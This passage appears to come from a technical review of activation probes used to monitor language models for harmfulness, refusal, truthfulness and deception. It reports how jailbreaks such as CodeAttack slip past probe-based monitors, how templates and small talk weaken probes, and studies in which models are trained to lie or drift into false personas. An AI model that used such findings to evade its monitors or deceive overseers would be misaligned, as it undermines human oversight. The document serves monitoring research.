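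For a monitor, the distinction matters most during a jailbreak. A successful jailbreak makes the model comply, so a probe that has learned to detect refusal is likely to give a low score when it should raise an alarm. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, jailbreak prompts had low refusal scores overall, but some still scored high for harmfulness. The researchers used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. On persuasion-based jailbreaks, it classified 75% of prompts correctly for a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, Meta's separate model for detecting unsafe text. Persuasion was one of Latent Guard's best cases, and Zhao and colleagues describe the detector as competitive with Llama Guard overall.

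The researchers found that harmfulness directions can differ between categories of risk, whereas refusal directions are more consistent. A harmfulness probe trained on requests about weapons might therefore do worse on requests about fraud, even when it is applied at the right token.

### How depth and the type of attack matter

The angle between the two directions depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers, about 20 to 28. Moving a probe from the last request token to the template token should therefore hurt its performance less at layer 12 than at layer 27, although the researchers only compared angles and did not test transferred probes.

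They also computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from the first 32 tokens of the reply. At layer 27, the reply's harmfulness direction remained aligned with the one at the last request token, and its refusal direction remained aligned with the one at the template token. The harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular to each other. So the harmfulness direction at the end of the request was more similar to the one from the reply than to the refusal direction at the template token, even though the template token comes before the reply. How the model uses a token seems to matter more here than how far away the token is.

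Successful jailbreaks affected the two prompt positions differently. The table shows the pattern at layer 27.

| Attack | Method | Harmfulness at the last request token | Refusal at the template token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Gives the model a persona | High | Low |
| PAIR | Rewrites the request | Low | High |
| CodeAttack | Disguises the request as code | Low | Low |

A harmfulness probe might catch DAN and a refusal probe might catch PAIR, but neither would catch CodeAttack. PAIR doesn't fit well with the idea that the template token shows what the model is about to do, because these models complied despite a high refusal score.

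During the reply, DAN and PAIR scored much like plain harmful prompts, and CodeAttack scored somewhat above harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues take this to mean that models recognise harmful content while writing it. But the researchers measured each type of attack at the reply token where its score peaked. Someone running a monitor wouldn't know in advance where that peak would be, so the signal would probably be less clear in use.

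Their method, HARC, fine-tunes a model so that harmful prompts activate both directions. For each harmful prompt, training minimises

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm is the cosine between the activation at the last request token and the harmfulness direction, p_ref is the equivalent for refusal at the template token, and m is a margin. The penalty disappears only when both cosines reach m. For harmless prompts, training penalises positive cosines instead. Similar penalties apply to the reply, and further terms train explicit refusals and preserve the model's behaviour on harmless text.

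HARC reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced the rates to 15.7% and 25.7%, so a large part of the gain doesn't depend on the coupling. HARC's clearer benefit was fewer needless refusals. On Llama, the model refused 3.5% of XSTest's safe prompts with HARC, compared with 23.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 10.9% for the original model. CodeAttack still succeeded 29.0% of the time on Llama, down from 35.0%, which makes sense if there was little signal in either direction to amplify.

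Fine-tuning of this kind also affects existing probes. As training changed the activations, the old directions stopped matching them, so Chua and colleagues computed new directions every 200 steps and blended them with the old ones. By the end of training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much closer together in the trained layers and later layers. Anyone using separate probes for harmfulness and refusal would need to check after such training that the probes still measure different things.

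### Harmful requests inside a longer prompt

Many probes read only the final prompt token, which is convenient because one score covers the whole prompt. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested how well this works when a jailbreak surrounds the harmful request with other text. The probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, which runs a probe before the model replies and activates an extra refusal mechanism if the score is high. Each probe reduces the final token's activation to 64 numbers and uses them to classify the prompt. The training data contained plain harmful and harmless prompts but no jailbreaks.

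Doda tested the probes on harmful requests left out of training, then put the same requests into jailbreak templates to make 900 prompts. Doda also used prompts from XSTest that sound harmful but are harmless. The table also gives results for a second method, the path model, which uses every token in the user's message.

| Model | Plain requests caught by final-token probe | Jailbreaks caught by final-token probe | Jailbreaks caught by path model | False positives of final-token probe | False positives of path model |
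|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

The requests were the same in both tests, so the template caused the final-token probes to miss more of them. Lowering the threshold would catch more jailbreaks but raise the already high false-positive rates. Reducing the activation to 1,024 numbers instead of 64 didn't solve the problem either. It raised the share of jailbreaks caught to 78.0% on Llama, made almost no difference on Mistral, and lowered it to 55.7% on OLMo3.

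Doda then ran the same probes over the earlier tokens. In 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks, the original request appeared word for word and could be located automatically. In all 279, the probe gave a high score somewhere within the request. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the final token. Scores for plain harmful requests stayed high through the final token.

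Harmless prompts follow the same pattern, so it is not strong evidence that the probe detected the harmful request and that the signal then faded. On Llama, the highest token score in an XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998, and the final score averaged 0.229. Taking the maximum over all tokens flagged every jailbreak and every XSTest prompt on all three models. A probe trained only on final tokens may give high scores to many earlier tokens, whose activations were not in its training data. The high score within a harmful request would be stronger evidence of detection if harmless passages of similar length scored lower.

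The path model is better evidence that earlier tokens contain useful information. Doda reduced every token's activation to 64 dimensions and fitted two hidden Markov models, one to harmful training prompts and the other to harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as switching between a few states, here two, each with its own typical activations. The score of a new prompt is

s = (1/T) · [log p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)]

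where z₁ to z_T are the reduced activations of the T tokens in the user's message. A higher score means that the sequence looks more like the harmful training prompts. Doda set the threshold on training data alone. The path model recovered 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the final-token probe had missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral, and 310 of 328 on OLMo3.

The path model also raised fewer false alarms, so it did not simply trade one kind of error for another. It is less clear that token order matters, because a classifier trained on the average activation might have done as well. The test also lacked harmless requests in the same jailbreak templates, which would have shown whether the path model detects the request or the unusual text around it. Within each set of prompts, the correlation between length and score ranged from −0.03 to 0.48, so length may explain some of the difference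 between long jailbreaks and short XSTest questions. Doda presents the path model as a diagnostic tool, not a finished detector.

### Lies followed by small talk

Truth probes have a similar problem when the conversation continues after a false statement. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) turned 5,202 true and false statements on six topics into short conversations in three formats, each ending with the assistant making the statement. Longer versions added unrelated small talk after it. The researchers wrote all the replies in advance, so a "lie" here is just a false statement attributed to the assistant.

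Linear probes were trained on the last token's activation in layers 12 to 20 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and always tested on a topic left out of training. Probes trained on single statements worked quite well on short conversations that ended with the lie. Both these probes and those trained on short conversations worked very poorly on the longer conversations.

A shift in all the scores can't explain this failure, because the researchers subtracted the average activation for each format and topic before training and testing. The test therefore compares only directions, but the probe couldn't score a single new conversation without an estimate of the right average.

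Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suspected that small talk weakens the last token's attention to the lie. They added a fixed phrase to the end of every conversation, asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. With the phrase added, probes trained on short conversations did much better on long ones in every format. Accuracy fell slightly in some cases when probes were trained on one short format and tested on another.

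A control phrase that asked the model to count letters also helped, though less. Counting letters doesn't obviously require information about truth, so part of the improvement probably came from ending every conversation with the same words, which makes the final activations more alike. The extra gain from asking about lies suggests that this phrase also led attention to carry more of the relevant information forward. Plots of the Llama activations fit this explanation. Without a phrase, the longer conversations occupied a much smaller region of the plotted plane than the short ones, but with the phrase about lies, the two regions had similar sizes and shapes.

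*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses a similar method to detect harmful replies. At intervals during the reply, the system temporarily inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant turn and applies a probe to them. Probes on these tokens had higher training accuracy than probes on the last generated token, at every layer in every model family tested. Training accuracy is weak evidence of how well a probe will detect new attacks. Each check takes about as long as generating one token, or roughly 25 milliseconds.

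### Two choices of token

Fixed template tokens aren't always the better place to probe. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, probes scored 99.2% on the last word of the choice and about 93% on a template token. Each position had its own newly trained probe, so the gain shows that the information is easier to decode at the last word, not that a probe transfers well between positions.

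The user's message in that test already contained the short-term or long-term choice, so the probe had to identify something in the text. When the model instead had to make the choice itself, activations for short-term and long-term preferences overlapped heavily at the marker that closes the user's turn but were clearly separate by the word "assistant" a few tokens later. As with harmfulness and refusal, activations at the end of the user's text were useful for detecting its content, and those at the template tokens for predicting the model's decision.

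The 99.2% score may partly reflect wording. At the first layer, where an activation still depends heavily on the current word, a probe on the last word of the choice reached about 80%. But the best probe also scored above 95% on a second dataset with different vocabulary, so it had learned more than a few words specific to the first dataset.

A poor result at the last token can also have more than one cause. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked in six models for a direction that distinguishes tests from real use. They computed it from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an evaluator, then tested it on real user prompts and on prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. But in Nemotron3-49B, the last-token probe reached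 about 0.8 in the earliest layers and stayed near chance in all later layers.

When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all the prompt's tokens instead, the AUROC in the middle and late layers was about 0.3, while random directions stayed close to 0.5. The probe therefore still separated the two groups, but with the sign reversed. A threshold set on two other benchmarks also put MASK prompts on the wrong side, so the sign depended on the benchmark. The later layers still contained the distinction somewhere in the prompt, but a monitor with a fixed sign would have treated many tests as real use. The averages don't show whether the last token contained the distinction too.

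### Missing information or a different direction

If a probe fails at a token before the harmful or false words, the model probably hasn't processed those words yet. If it fails at a later token, the information may be present along another direction, or attention may not have copied it there.

Retraining at the new token can help tell these cases apart, but it needs matched examples. A researcher could test whether template tokens still encode harmfulness by training a probe there only on requests that the model accepts, some harmful and some harmless. For Doda's missed jailbreaks, a researcher could train a final-token probe on harmful and harmless requests in the same templates. If that probe worked on new templates, the original probes had been using the wrong direction. The path model can't answer this question because it reads other tokens.

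Whether earlier tokens help also depends on the amount of training data. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) used true and false statements and three Qwen2.5 models to compare a probe on the last token with one that learns how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens. The last-token probe did better with 100 labelled examples, but the learned weights did better with 10,000. Researchers with too few examples to make use of earlier tokens could therefore wrongly conclude that those tokens add nothing.

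Even when a probe retrained on the final token fails, the information may still be available at earlier tokens. One way to check is to append a question about the property. If a probe works after the question but no probe works before it, the earlier tokens contained enough for the model to work out the answer. But the question may have caused the model to compute something it otherwise wouldn't have. A probe read after "does this conversation contain a lie?" might detect a falsehood that played no part in the model's behaviour before the question.

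## When a direction changes meaning during a conversation

A question at the end of a conversation can also test whether the conversation has changed what a probe's direction represents. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used such questions to test one probe from the start of a conversation to its end, keeping the layer and type of token fixed and changing only the preceding text. After some conversations, the probe scored false answers about the conversation's topic as more factual than true ones, but it still ranked answers on unrelated topics correctly.

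### The margin score

The main experiments used Google's Gemma 3 27B. A language model drafted yes/no questions and rewrote each one to reverse the correct answer, so "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often and a probe could not do well by favouring either word. The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand. Generic questions covered basic science ("Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?") and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Other questions concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", which asks about subjective experience.

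To test a question at some point in a conversation, the researchers added it as the next user message and filled in the reply, once with "Yes" and once with "No". The probe read the activation at that answer token, so it also scored the answer that the model would not have given. It was a logistic regression, trained on 90% of the generic questions to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. The researchers summarised its scores as

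margin = Σᵢ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score, qᵢ a question, aᵢ⁺ its factual answer and aᵢ⁻ the other answer. Here is an invented example with two questions:

| Question | When asked | Score of factual answer | Score of other answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Before the conversation | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| B | Before the conversation | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| A | After the conversation | −3 | 1 | −4 |
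| B | After the conversation | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The margin falls from 7 to −3. The probe still ranks the answers to question B correctly, so a negative margin does not mean that the ranking has reversed for every question. Like AUROC, the margin doesn't change if all the scores shift by the same amount, so it can't show whether a threshold still works.

### Opposite day and two longer conversations

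The first experiment used a three-turn prompt. The user announces that it is opposite day and asks for reversed answers, the model agrees, and two examples follow. In one, the model places the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The announcement alone weakened the probe's separation of factual from non-factual answers, and the examples reversed it. A probe for ethical answers also reversed. Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern, with more noise, in Qwen3 14B.

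This probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, rather than which answer was factually correct. The two are almost always the same in ordinary chat, so the probe could have fit the training data by learning either one. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data, still labelled by the facts, and used the retrained probe in the experiments that followed.

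They then replayed two longer conversations as if Gemma had written them, though it had not. One was a published conversation with a model about its own consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, the margin became negative for questions about the topic but stayed roughly the same for generic questions. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the percentage that were correct.

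| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | 0% |

The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result, because the correct answers about the model's consciousness are open to dispute. In the consciousness conversation, all the answers' scores also moved towards the non-factual side, so a fixed threshold would have misclassified some answers even without the reversal.

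The margin changed in much the same way when the researchers sent Gemma the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies, so the reversal did not depend on replaying someone else's words. The original probe, trained without opposite-day examples, gave similar results on both conversations, so adding those examples to the training did not protect against this kind of change.

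Reading a different layer would not have avoided the problem. Probes began to separate factual from non-factual answers reliably at about layers 24 to 26 of Gemma's 62, and the reversal appeared there and in the later layers. The reversal was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, which may be worse at using a long context.

### Changing sides in an argument

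Another script had two copies of a language model argue about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the probe's scores swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. A single exchange could also undo much of the chakra reversal. In that exchange, the user said that the model had been being evaluated and asked it to review the conversation, and the scripted reply criticised the earlier claims. The margin for chakra questions rose substantially but did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions fell, although the model still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

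Fiction moved the margin much less than the conversations did. The margin hardly changed after Gemma was shown as the author of a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name. False or fantastic text is therefore not enough to reverse the scores. It seems to matter whether the model itself has been taking the position.

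These results come from only a few conversations, because each conversation needed its own set of questions. The questions may also have affected the results, since asking the model about qualia could prompt it to resume a role.

The reversals have three main explanations, each with different consequences for a monitor. The probe may have learned a feature that only correlates with truth in its training data. The conversation may have changed what the model represents as true. Or the direction may track which statements fit the model's current role.

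### A probe that learned the wrong feature

A simple game shows how a truth probe can reverse without any loss of information. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave models a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true bit and the answer that the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be detecting either. With a rival they are always opposites. The same scores must therefore satisfy

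AUROC(true bit) + AUROC(called-for answer) = 1

on rival trials. A truth probe with an AUROC near 0 is also an excellent probe for the answer that the game calls for.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied on every rival trial tested. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled lies, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole gain. The prompt also states the bit, and the probe may have detected a stored copy of it. Still, the ally-trained probe's reversed scores were clearly not evidence that the model had lost information about the truth.

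Retraining can also introduce this problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and trained a new probe for each instruction on the ally trials. The new probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe, trained with a separate reference prompt, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On one prompt, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986, but both classified the honest ally trials perfectly, so testing only on honest examples would not have shown which probe was better.

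Deception probes have similar weaknesses when a model plays a character. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) prompted models to adopt 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected each persona's false answers and the ordinary assistant's true ones. In the normal test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In a harder test, both answers followed the persona's prompt. In a separate compliance test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. The table gives AUROCs for five of the probes on Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues used.

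| Training data | Own prompts | Same persona prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and untruthful instructions, same statements | 0.982 | 0.201 | 0.000 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (the standard deception probe) | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.074 |
| Model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.962 | 0.595 | 0.625 |
| True and false replies to the same prompts | 0.885 | 0.934 | 0.989 |
| Simple facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.988 |

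The last row shows the researchers' own probe. They added training examples in which the model is told to answer "No" when the correct answer is "Yes", or the reverse, and labeled both possible replies by whether they were factually correct. Theirs was the only probe tested that scored at least 0.900 on all three models, with and without the shared prompt.

Compliance explains only part of the pattern. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on each of three tests, which covered compliance, likely answers and a persona's private beliefs. It scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt.

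If the probe in Lampinen and colleagues' study reversed because it tracked the wrong feature, that feature must be a specific one, because the probe still worked on generic questions. The opposite-day training examples separated the facts from the answer an instruction calls for, but not from the answer the model's current character would give, since that character was still the ordinary assistant. A probe could therefore pass the opposite-day test and still track the answers of a character who believes in chakras, rather than the facts.

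This is the most hopeful explanation for monitoring, because better training data might fix the probe. The results of von Klinski and colleagues support some optimism, but their instructions to answer wrongly closely resemble opposite day, which didn't prevent the reversals. They tested only single-turn prompts, and even on those, their probe's AUROC on Gemma 3 dropped to 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books.

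### A change in what the model represents as true

The probe might instead be accurately tracking a change in what the model represents as true. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that earlier sentences supporting or contradicting a claim changed its probe score, as they should, but that irrelevant context often changed it too. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a standard truth probe scored false facts supplied in a prompt more like known truths than known falsehoods.

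The argument between two models is hard to explain as a change in the model's view, because that view would have to be unstable enough to change whenever the other side spoke. The chakra reversal also shrank after a single exchange. The replayed conversations are weaker evidence against this explanation, because a model might be persuaded by words it did not write.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether role-play changes a model's view, using 15 historical personas such as Darwin. For each persona, the researchers wrote false claims that the persona would have believed and false claims on the same topics that it would have rejected. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to play a persona reliably changed what the model said. However, claims the persona would have believed scored only slightly higher than those it would have rejected, and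 still far below true statements.

Training could change the scores more. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, ordinary fine-tuning on a persona's answers raised the scores of claims the persona believed by only 0.05, while a more intensive method of character training raised them by 0.124. The largest change came from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples behaves badly in general. After training on harmful medical advice, the scores of statements that denied or praised historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

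The researchers also had each model assert a false claim and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned personas defended the claim 14.2% of the time, the intensively trained ones 62.3%, and the misaligned model 56%. Probe scores are more convincing as a measure of the model's view when they match the results of a behavioural test. Here they matched for ordinary persona training and emergent misalignment, but less well for intensive character training, which changed behaviour much more than it changed the scores.

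The small effect of these persona prompts still seems to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. Telling a model "you are Darwin" makes the pretence obvious, as the stories did, while nothing in the consciousness conversation states that the model is acting. That could explain the difference, but so could the experiments' different models, questions and probes.

The choice of layer may also matter. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on plain statements without chat formatting. On chat-formatted statements, it had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but performed at chance at layers 24 to 30. Von Klinski and colleagues tested a similar plain-statement probe at layer 18 of the same model, where it scored only 0.607 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. Training and testing it on the token that ends the assistant's turn, instead of the last token of the statement, raised this to 0.898.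 Much of its failure therefore came from the choice of token rather than the persona.

If a conversation changes which claims the model represents as true, a monitor for lies should not flag the claims it now makes, because the model no longer represents them as false. Users would still receive false information, and catching it would require comparing the claims with an outside source or with the same model's answers in an empty context.

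### A direction that follows the current role

Lampinen and colleagues favour the role explanation, and it fits their results best. The scores followed whichever side was speaking in the argument, stories had little effect, and replayed conversations had about the same effect as real ones. Generic questions kept their scores because a character who believes in chakras can still know that sound does not travel through a vacuum. The partial recovery after the correction is harder to explain this way, unless traces of the earlier role remained.

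*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives independent evidence that conversations can change a model's role. It measures a direction from the average activation of models playing other characters to the average activation of the ordinary assistant. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, three models stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked philosophical questions about AI. The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how much that position changed from the previous reply. Because the position depends so heavily on the latest message, it could easily swing back and forth in an argument. However, nobody has shown that movement along this axis causes factuality scores to reverse.

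A monitor that scores truth relative to the assistant's current role would be least useful when that role leads the assistant to say false things. For example, an assistant that has drifted into encouraging a user's delusions would score as truthful because its answers fit the character it is playing. But a second probe could detect this drift away from the ordinary assistant and warn that the truth scores are no longer reliable, even if it can't identify which claims are false.

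To distinguish a changed role from a changed view, researchers could train a probe on topic questions asked before and after several role-play conversations, labeling each answer as factually true or false. They could then test the probe on a new conversation. If the probe still worked, the model would still represent the ordinary answer somewhere while playing the role. The persona results on Gemma 3 suggest that this often happens, at least after a single prompt.

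Steering has a similar problem. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction at the token before the answer and tested the effect of steering Gemma along it. With no earlier conversation, steering made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes". After the chakra conversation, it made Gemma more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. After the consciousness conversation, it still worked roughly as intended. An intervention that passes a test in one long conversation can have the opposite effect in another.

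### How activations change with position

Even without a change of role, the activations a probe reads late in a text differ from those it reads near the start. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured this in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on ordinary text in *Priors in Time*. They estimated how many independent dimensions were needed to describe the activations at each position across many texts, and the number rose steadily over 500 tokens. It stayed nearly constant in artificial data whose statistics didn't change with position.

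A weighted sum of the activations in a 500-token context could also predict up to 80% of the variance in the current activation. By comparison, 500 random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would capture only about 12% of the variance of a random vector. The correlation between neighbouring activations also varied with their position, so the sequence was not stationary, meaning that its statistics were not constant.

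These findings contradict an assumption behind sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks each activation into a small number of features. Lubana and colleagues show that the standard training objective treats features at different tokens as independent and assumes that the number needed does not depend on position. They propose splitting each activation into two parts,

x(t) = x_predictable(t) + x_novel(t)

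where an attention step estimates the first part from earlier tokens and a sparse autoencoder describes what remains. In stories, the predictable part stayed similar within an event and changed at the boundary between events. The novel part followed individual words more closely.

A linear probe relies on the narrower assumption that its direction and threshold keep their meaning, but changing statistics can still make the threshold unreliable. Suppose harmless scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 near the start of a text, so a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If extra information later in the text raises the standard deviation to 1.5, the same threshold flags 6%. These measurements don't imply that a truth direction will reverse, though, because a direction can keep its meaning while the activations around it become more varied.

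Some probes keep working throughout a conversation. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models by instructing each model to take one extreme or the other. In turns 2 to 10, the probes still scored the two extremes in the right order in all 32 combinations of model and property, and the difference was statistically significant in 31. The typical scores drifted, mostly between the first two turns. The typical wellbeing score fell by 0.63 standard deviations from turn 1 to turn 10, but by only 0.17 from turn 2 onwards. For probes like these, a threshold set on later turns would need much less adjustment during the rest of the conversation than one set on first replies.

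## Predicting the answer from the reasoning

A reasoning model may write hundreds or thousands of tokens before its answer. A probe that could predict the answer from those tokens would let a monitor block a harmful answer before the user sees it. Developers can train a new probe at each point in the trace, or train one probe and reuse it at other points. Published results seem to conflict on whether a linear probe on a single token can predict the answer. In one study, such a probe beat every text-based monitor tested, but in another it did little better than guessing.

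### What the labels stand for

A probe's score halfway through the reasoning could reflect the answer the model would give if it had to stop there, the answer it will eventually give, or what it has already written. Suppose a model is working on a multiple-choice question. After ten sentences it has only described the options, but it would choose C if it had to answer then, and it later answers B. A probe that outputs C at that point matches the model's current leaning but not its final answer, and a reader could not have inferred either from the text so far. Each of these three targets needs its own labels and controls.

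| Target | Label for an activation | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Current leaning | The answer the model gives when the researcher ends the reasoning at that token | The same cut, with neutral filler in place of the reasoning |
| Final answer | The answer after the whole trace, assigned to every token in it | A predictor that sees only the prompt |
| Written text | What a reader would conclude from the text so far | Cases in which the text suggests one answer and the model gives another |

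Cutting off the reasoning can change the model's behaviour. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak up or stay silent. Cutting the reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler of the same length changed even more. Without normal reasoning, the model tends to speak up almost every time. A label obtained by cutting off the reasoning may therefore partly reflect the interruption.

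Labelling every token with the final answer creates a different problem. If a model always refuses certain requests, a probe can predict the refusal from the request alone. Near the end of the trace, a probe may also detect a sentence such as "I should refuse this", but a monitor that reads the text could then make the same prediction.

### Safe and unsafe answers

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, trained probes to predict whether a model would refuse a harmful request. They used five open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three were s1.1 models, fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1, and two were DeepSeek's own distilled models, trained on 800,000 examples. Such training weakens a model's refusals, and the reasoning often contains signs of both refusal and compliance. One s1.1 trace included statements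 that the request was illegal and that the model should not respond, but the model then gave the instructions.

Chan and colleagues split each trace into sentences. After each sentence, they ended the reasoning, let the model answer, and used an automatic grader to label the answer safe or unsafe. For the probe, they took the last-layer activation at the sentence's final token only, reduced it to 50 principal components, and fitted a logistic regression.

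They report F1, which combines precision (the share of answers predicted safe that really are safe) with recall (the share of safe answers that the probe finds):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives F1 as a percentage for s1.1-7B with 500-token traces. Safe answers are the positive class because they were the minority. The text monitors included GPT-4.1-nano, the benchmarks' own classifiers, and a fine-tuned text classifier.

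| Benchmark | Guessing | Best text monitor | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 27.0 | 52.1 | 69.1 |
| SORRY-Bench | 24.4 | 52.0 | 71.1 |
| HarmBench | 33.1 | 65.0 | 73.7 |

The probe also had the highest F1 on the other four models. On the two distilled models, however, a text classifier had a larger area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It scored 53.2 against the probe's 52.7 for the Qwen model, and 61.1 against 54.2 for the Llama model. The probe's higher F1 on those models may therefore reflect a better threshold rather than a better ranking.

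Seven computer science graduate students also read the reasoning for 60 requests and tried to predict the answers. They did worse than a probe trained on 100 examples. Students who had studied the same 100 examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they had picked up irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

### Moving the probe to earlier sentences

Chan and colleagues also tried to predict the final answer before the reasoning was complete, using s1.1-7B with traces of up to 4,000 tokens. They trained a new probe for each combination of the numbers of sentences already seen and still to come. After 30 to 40 sentences, these probes predicted an answer 50 sentences away with an F1 of about 50 to 60. After five sentences or fewer, F1 for distant answers was only 35 to 40.

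They also applied the probe trained on complete traces, unchanged, to earlier sentences, where it did better than the probes trained specifically for early prediction. This is good evidence that one direction can work over much of the reasoning, at least for this property and model.

Chan and colleagues suggest that the model largely settles on its answer early. The labels may also explain why the moved probe did better. Suppose the model changes its answer between sentence 20 and the end in 20% of traces. If a new probe is trained at sentence 20 on the final answers, one label in five contradicts the answer the model was leaning towards at that point. The moved probe was trained on activations paired with the answer that came immediately afterwards, so its labels were less noisy. It could still be wrong about the traces where the model changes its answer, but it might have found a better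 direction.

The prompt seems to account for much of the early prediction. Before any reasoning, the moved probe had an F1 of about 50, compared with 27 for guessing on the 500-token traces. F1 then rose nearly linearly to between 75 and 80 at the end of the trace. The rise was almost the same for 500-token and 4,000-token budgets, so the fraction of the trace written mattered more than the number of tokens. Chan and colleagues estimate that a monitor needs about half of the trace to make a reliable prediction.

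### Predicting the letter of an answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) got a much less favourable result for single tokens. They gave multiple-choice questions to DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, and trained probes to predict which of four letters the model would finally choose. The training questions came from MMLU-Redux, a test of general and specialist knowledge.

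A linear probe on single tokens predicted R1's final answer correctly 31.85% of the time at its best layer, averaged over positions in the text. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token so far, reached 87.98%. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%, about the same as guessing. Boppana and colleagues conclude that the model does not store its final answer in every token's activation, so a probe has to find the tokens whose activations contain it.

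That explanation is plausible, but part of the gap may come from the training settings, which they chose by testing attention probes and then reused for the linear probe. With a learning rate 100 times lower, even the attention probe scored only about 25.5%, so a linear probe with settings chosen for it might have done better.

The random-label test is also weaker than it looks. It was meant to check that the attention probe reads an answer from the model instead of working one out itself. But a probe trained on random labels can't predict answers to new questions, however powerful it is, so its failure doesn't rule out the second possibility. A better reason to trust the result is that a small probe trained on a few thousand questions could hardly have learned law, medicine and physics.

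For each layer, Boppana and colleagues trained one attention probe on traces cut at random points, then used it at every position. This shows that a single probe can work across the whole trace when it is trained on positions throughout, but not that a probe trained at one position would work at another. The probes transferred to new questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the R1 probe reached 67.77% without retraining, and further training on a few GPQA questions made almost no difference.

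### A near-chance result caused by rounding

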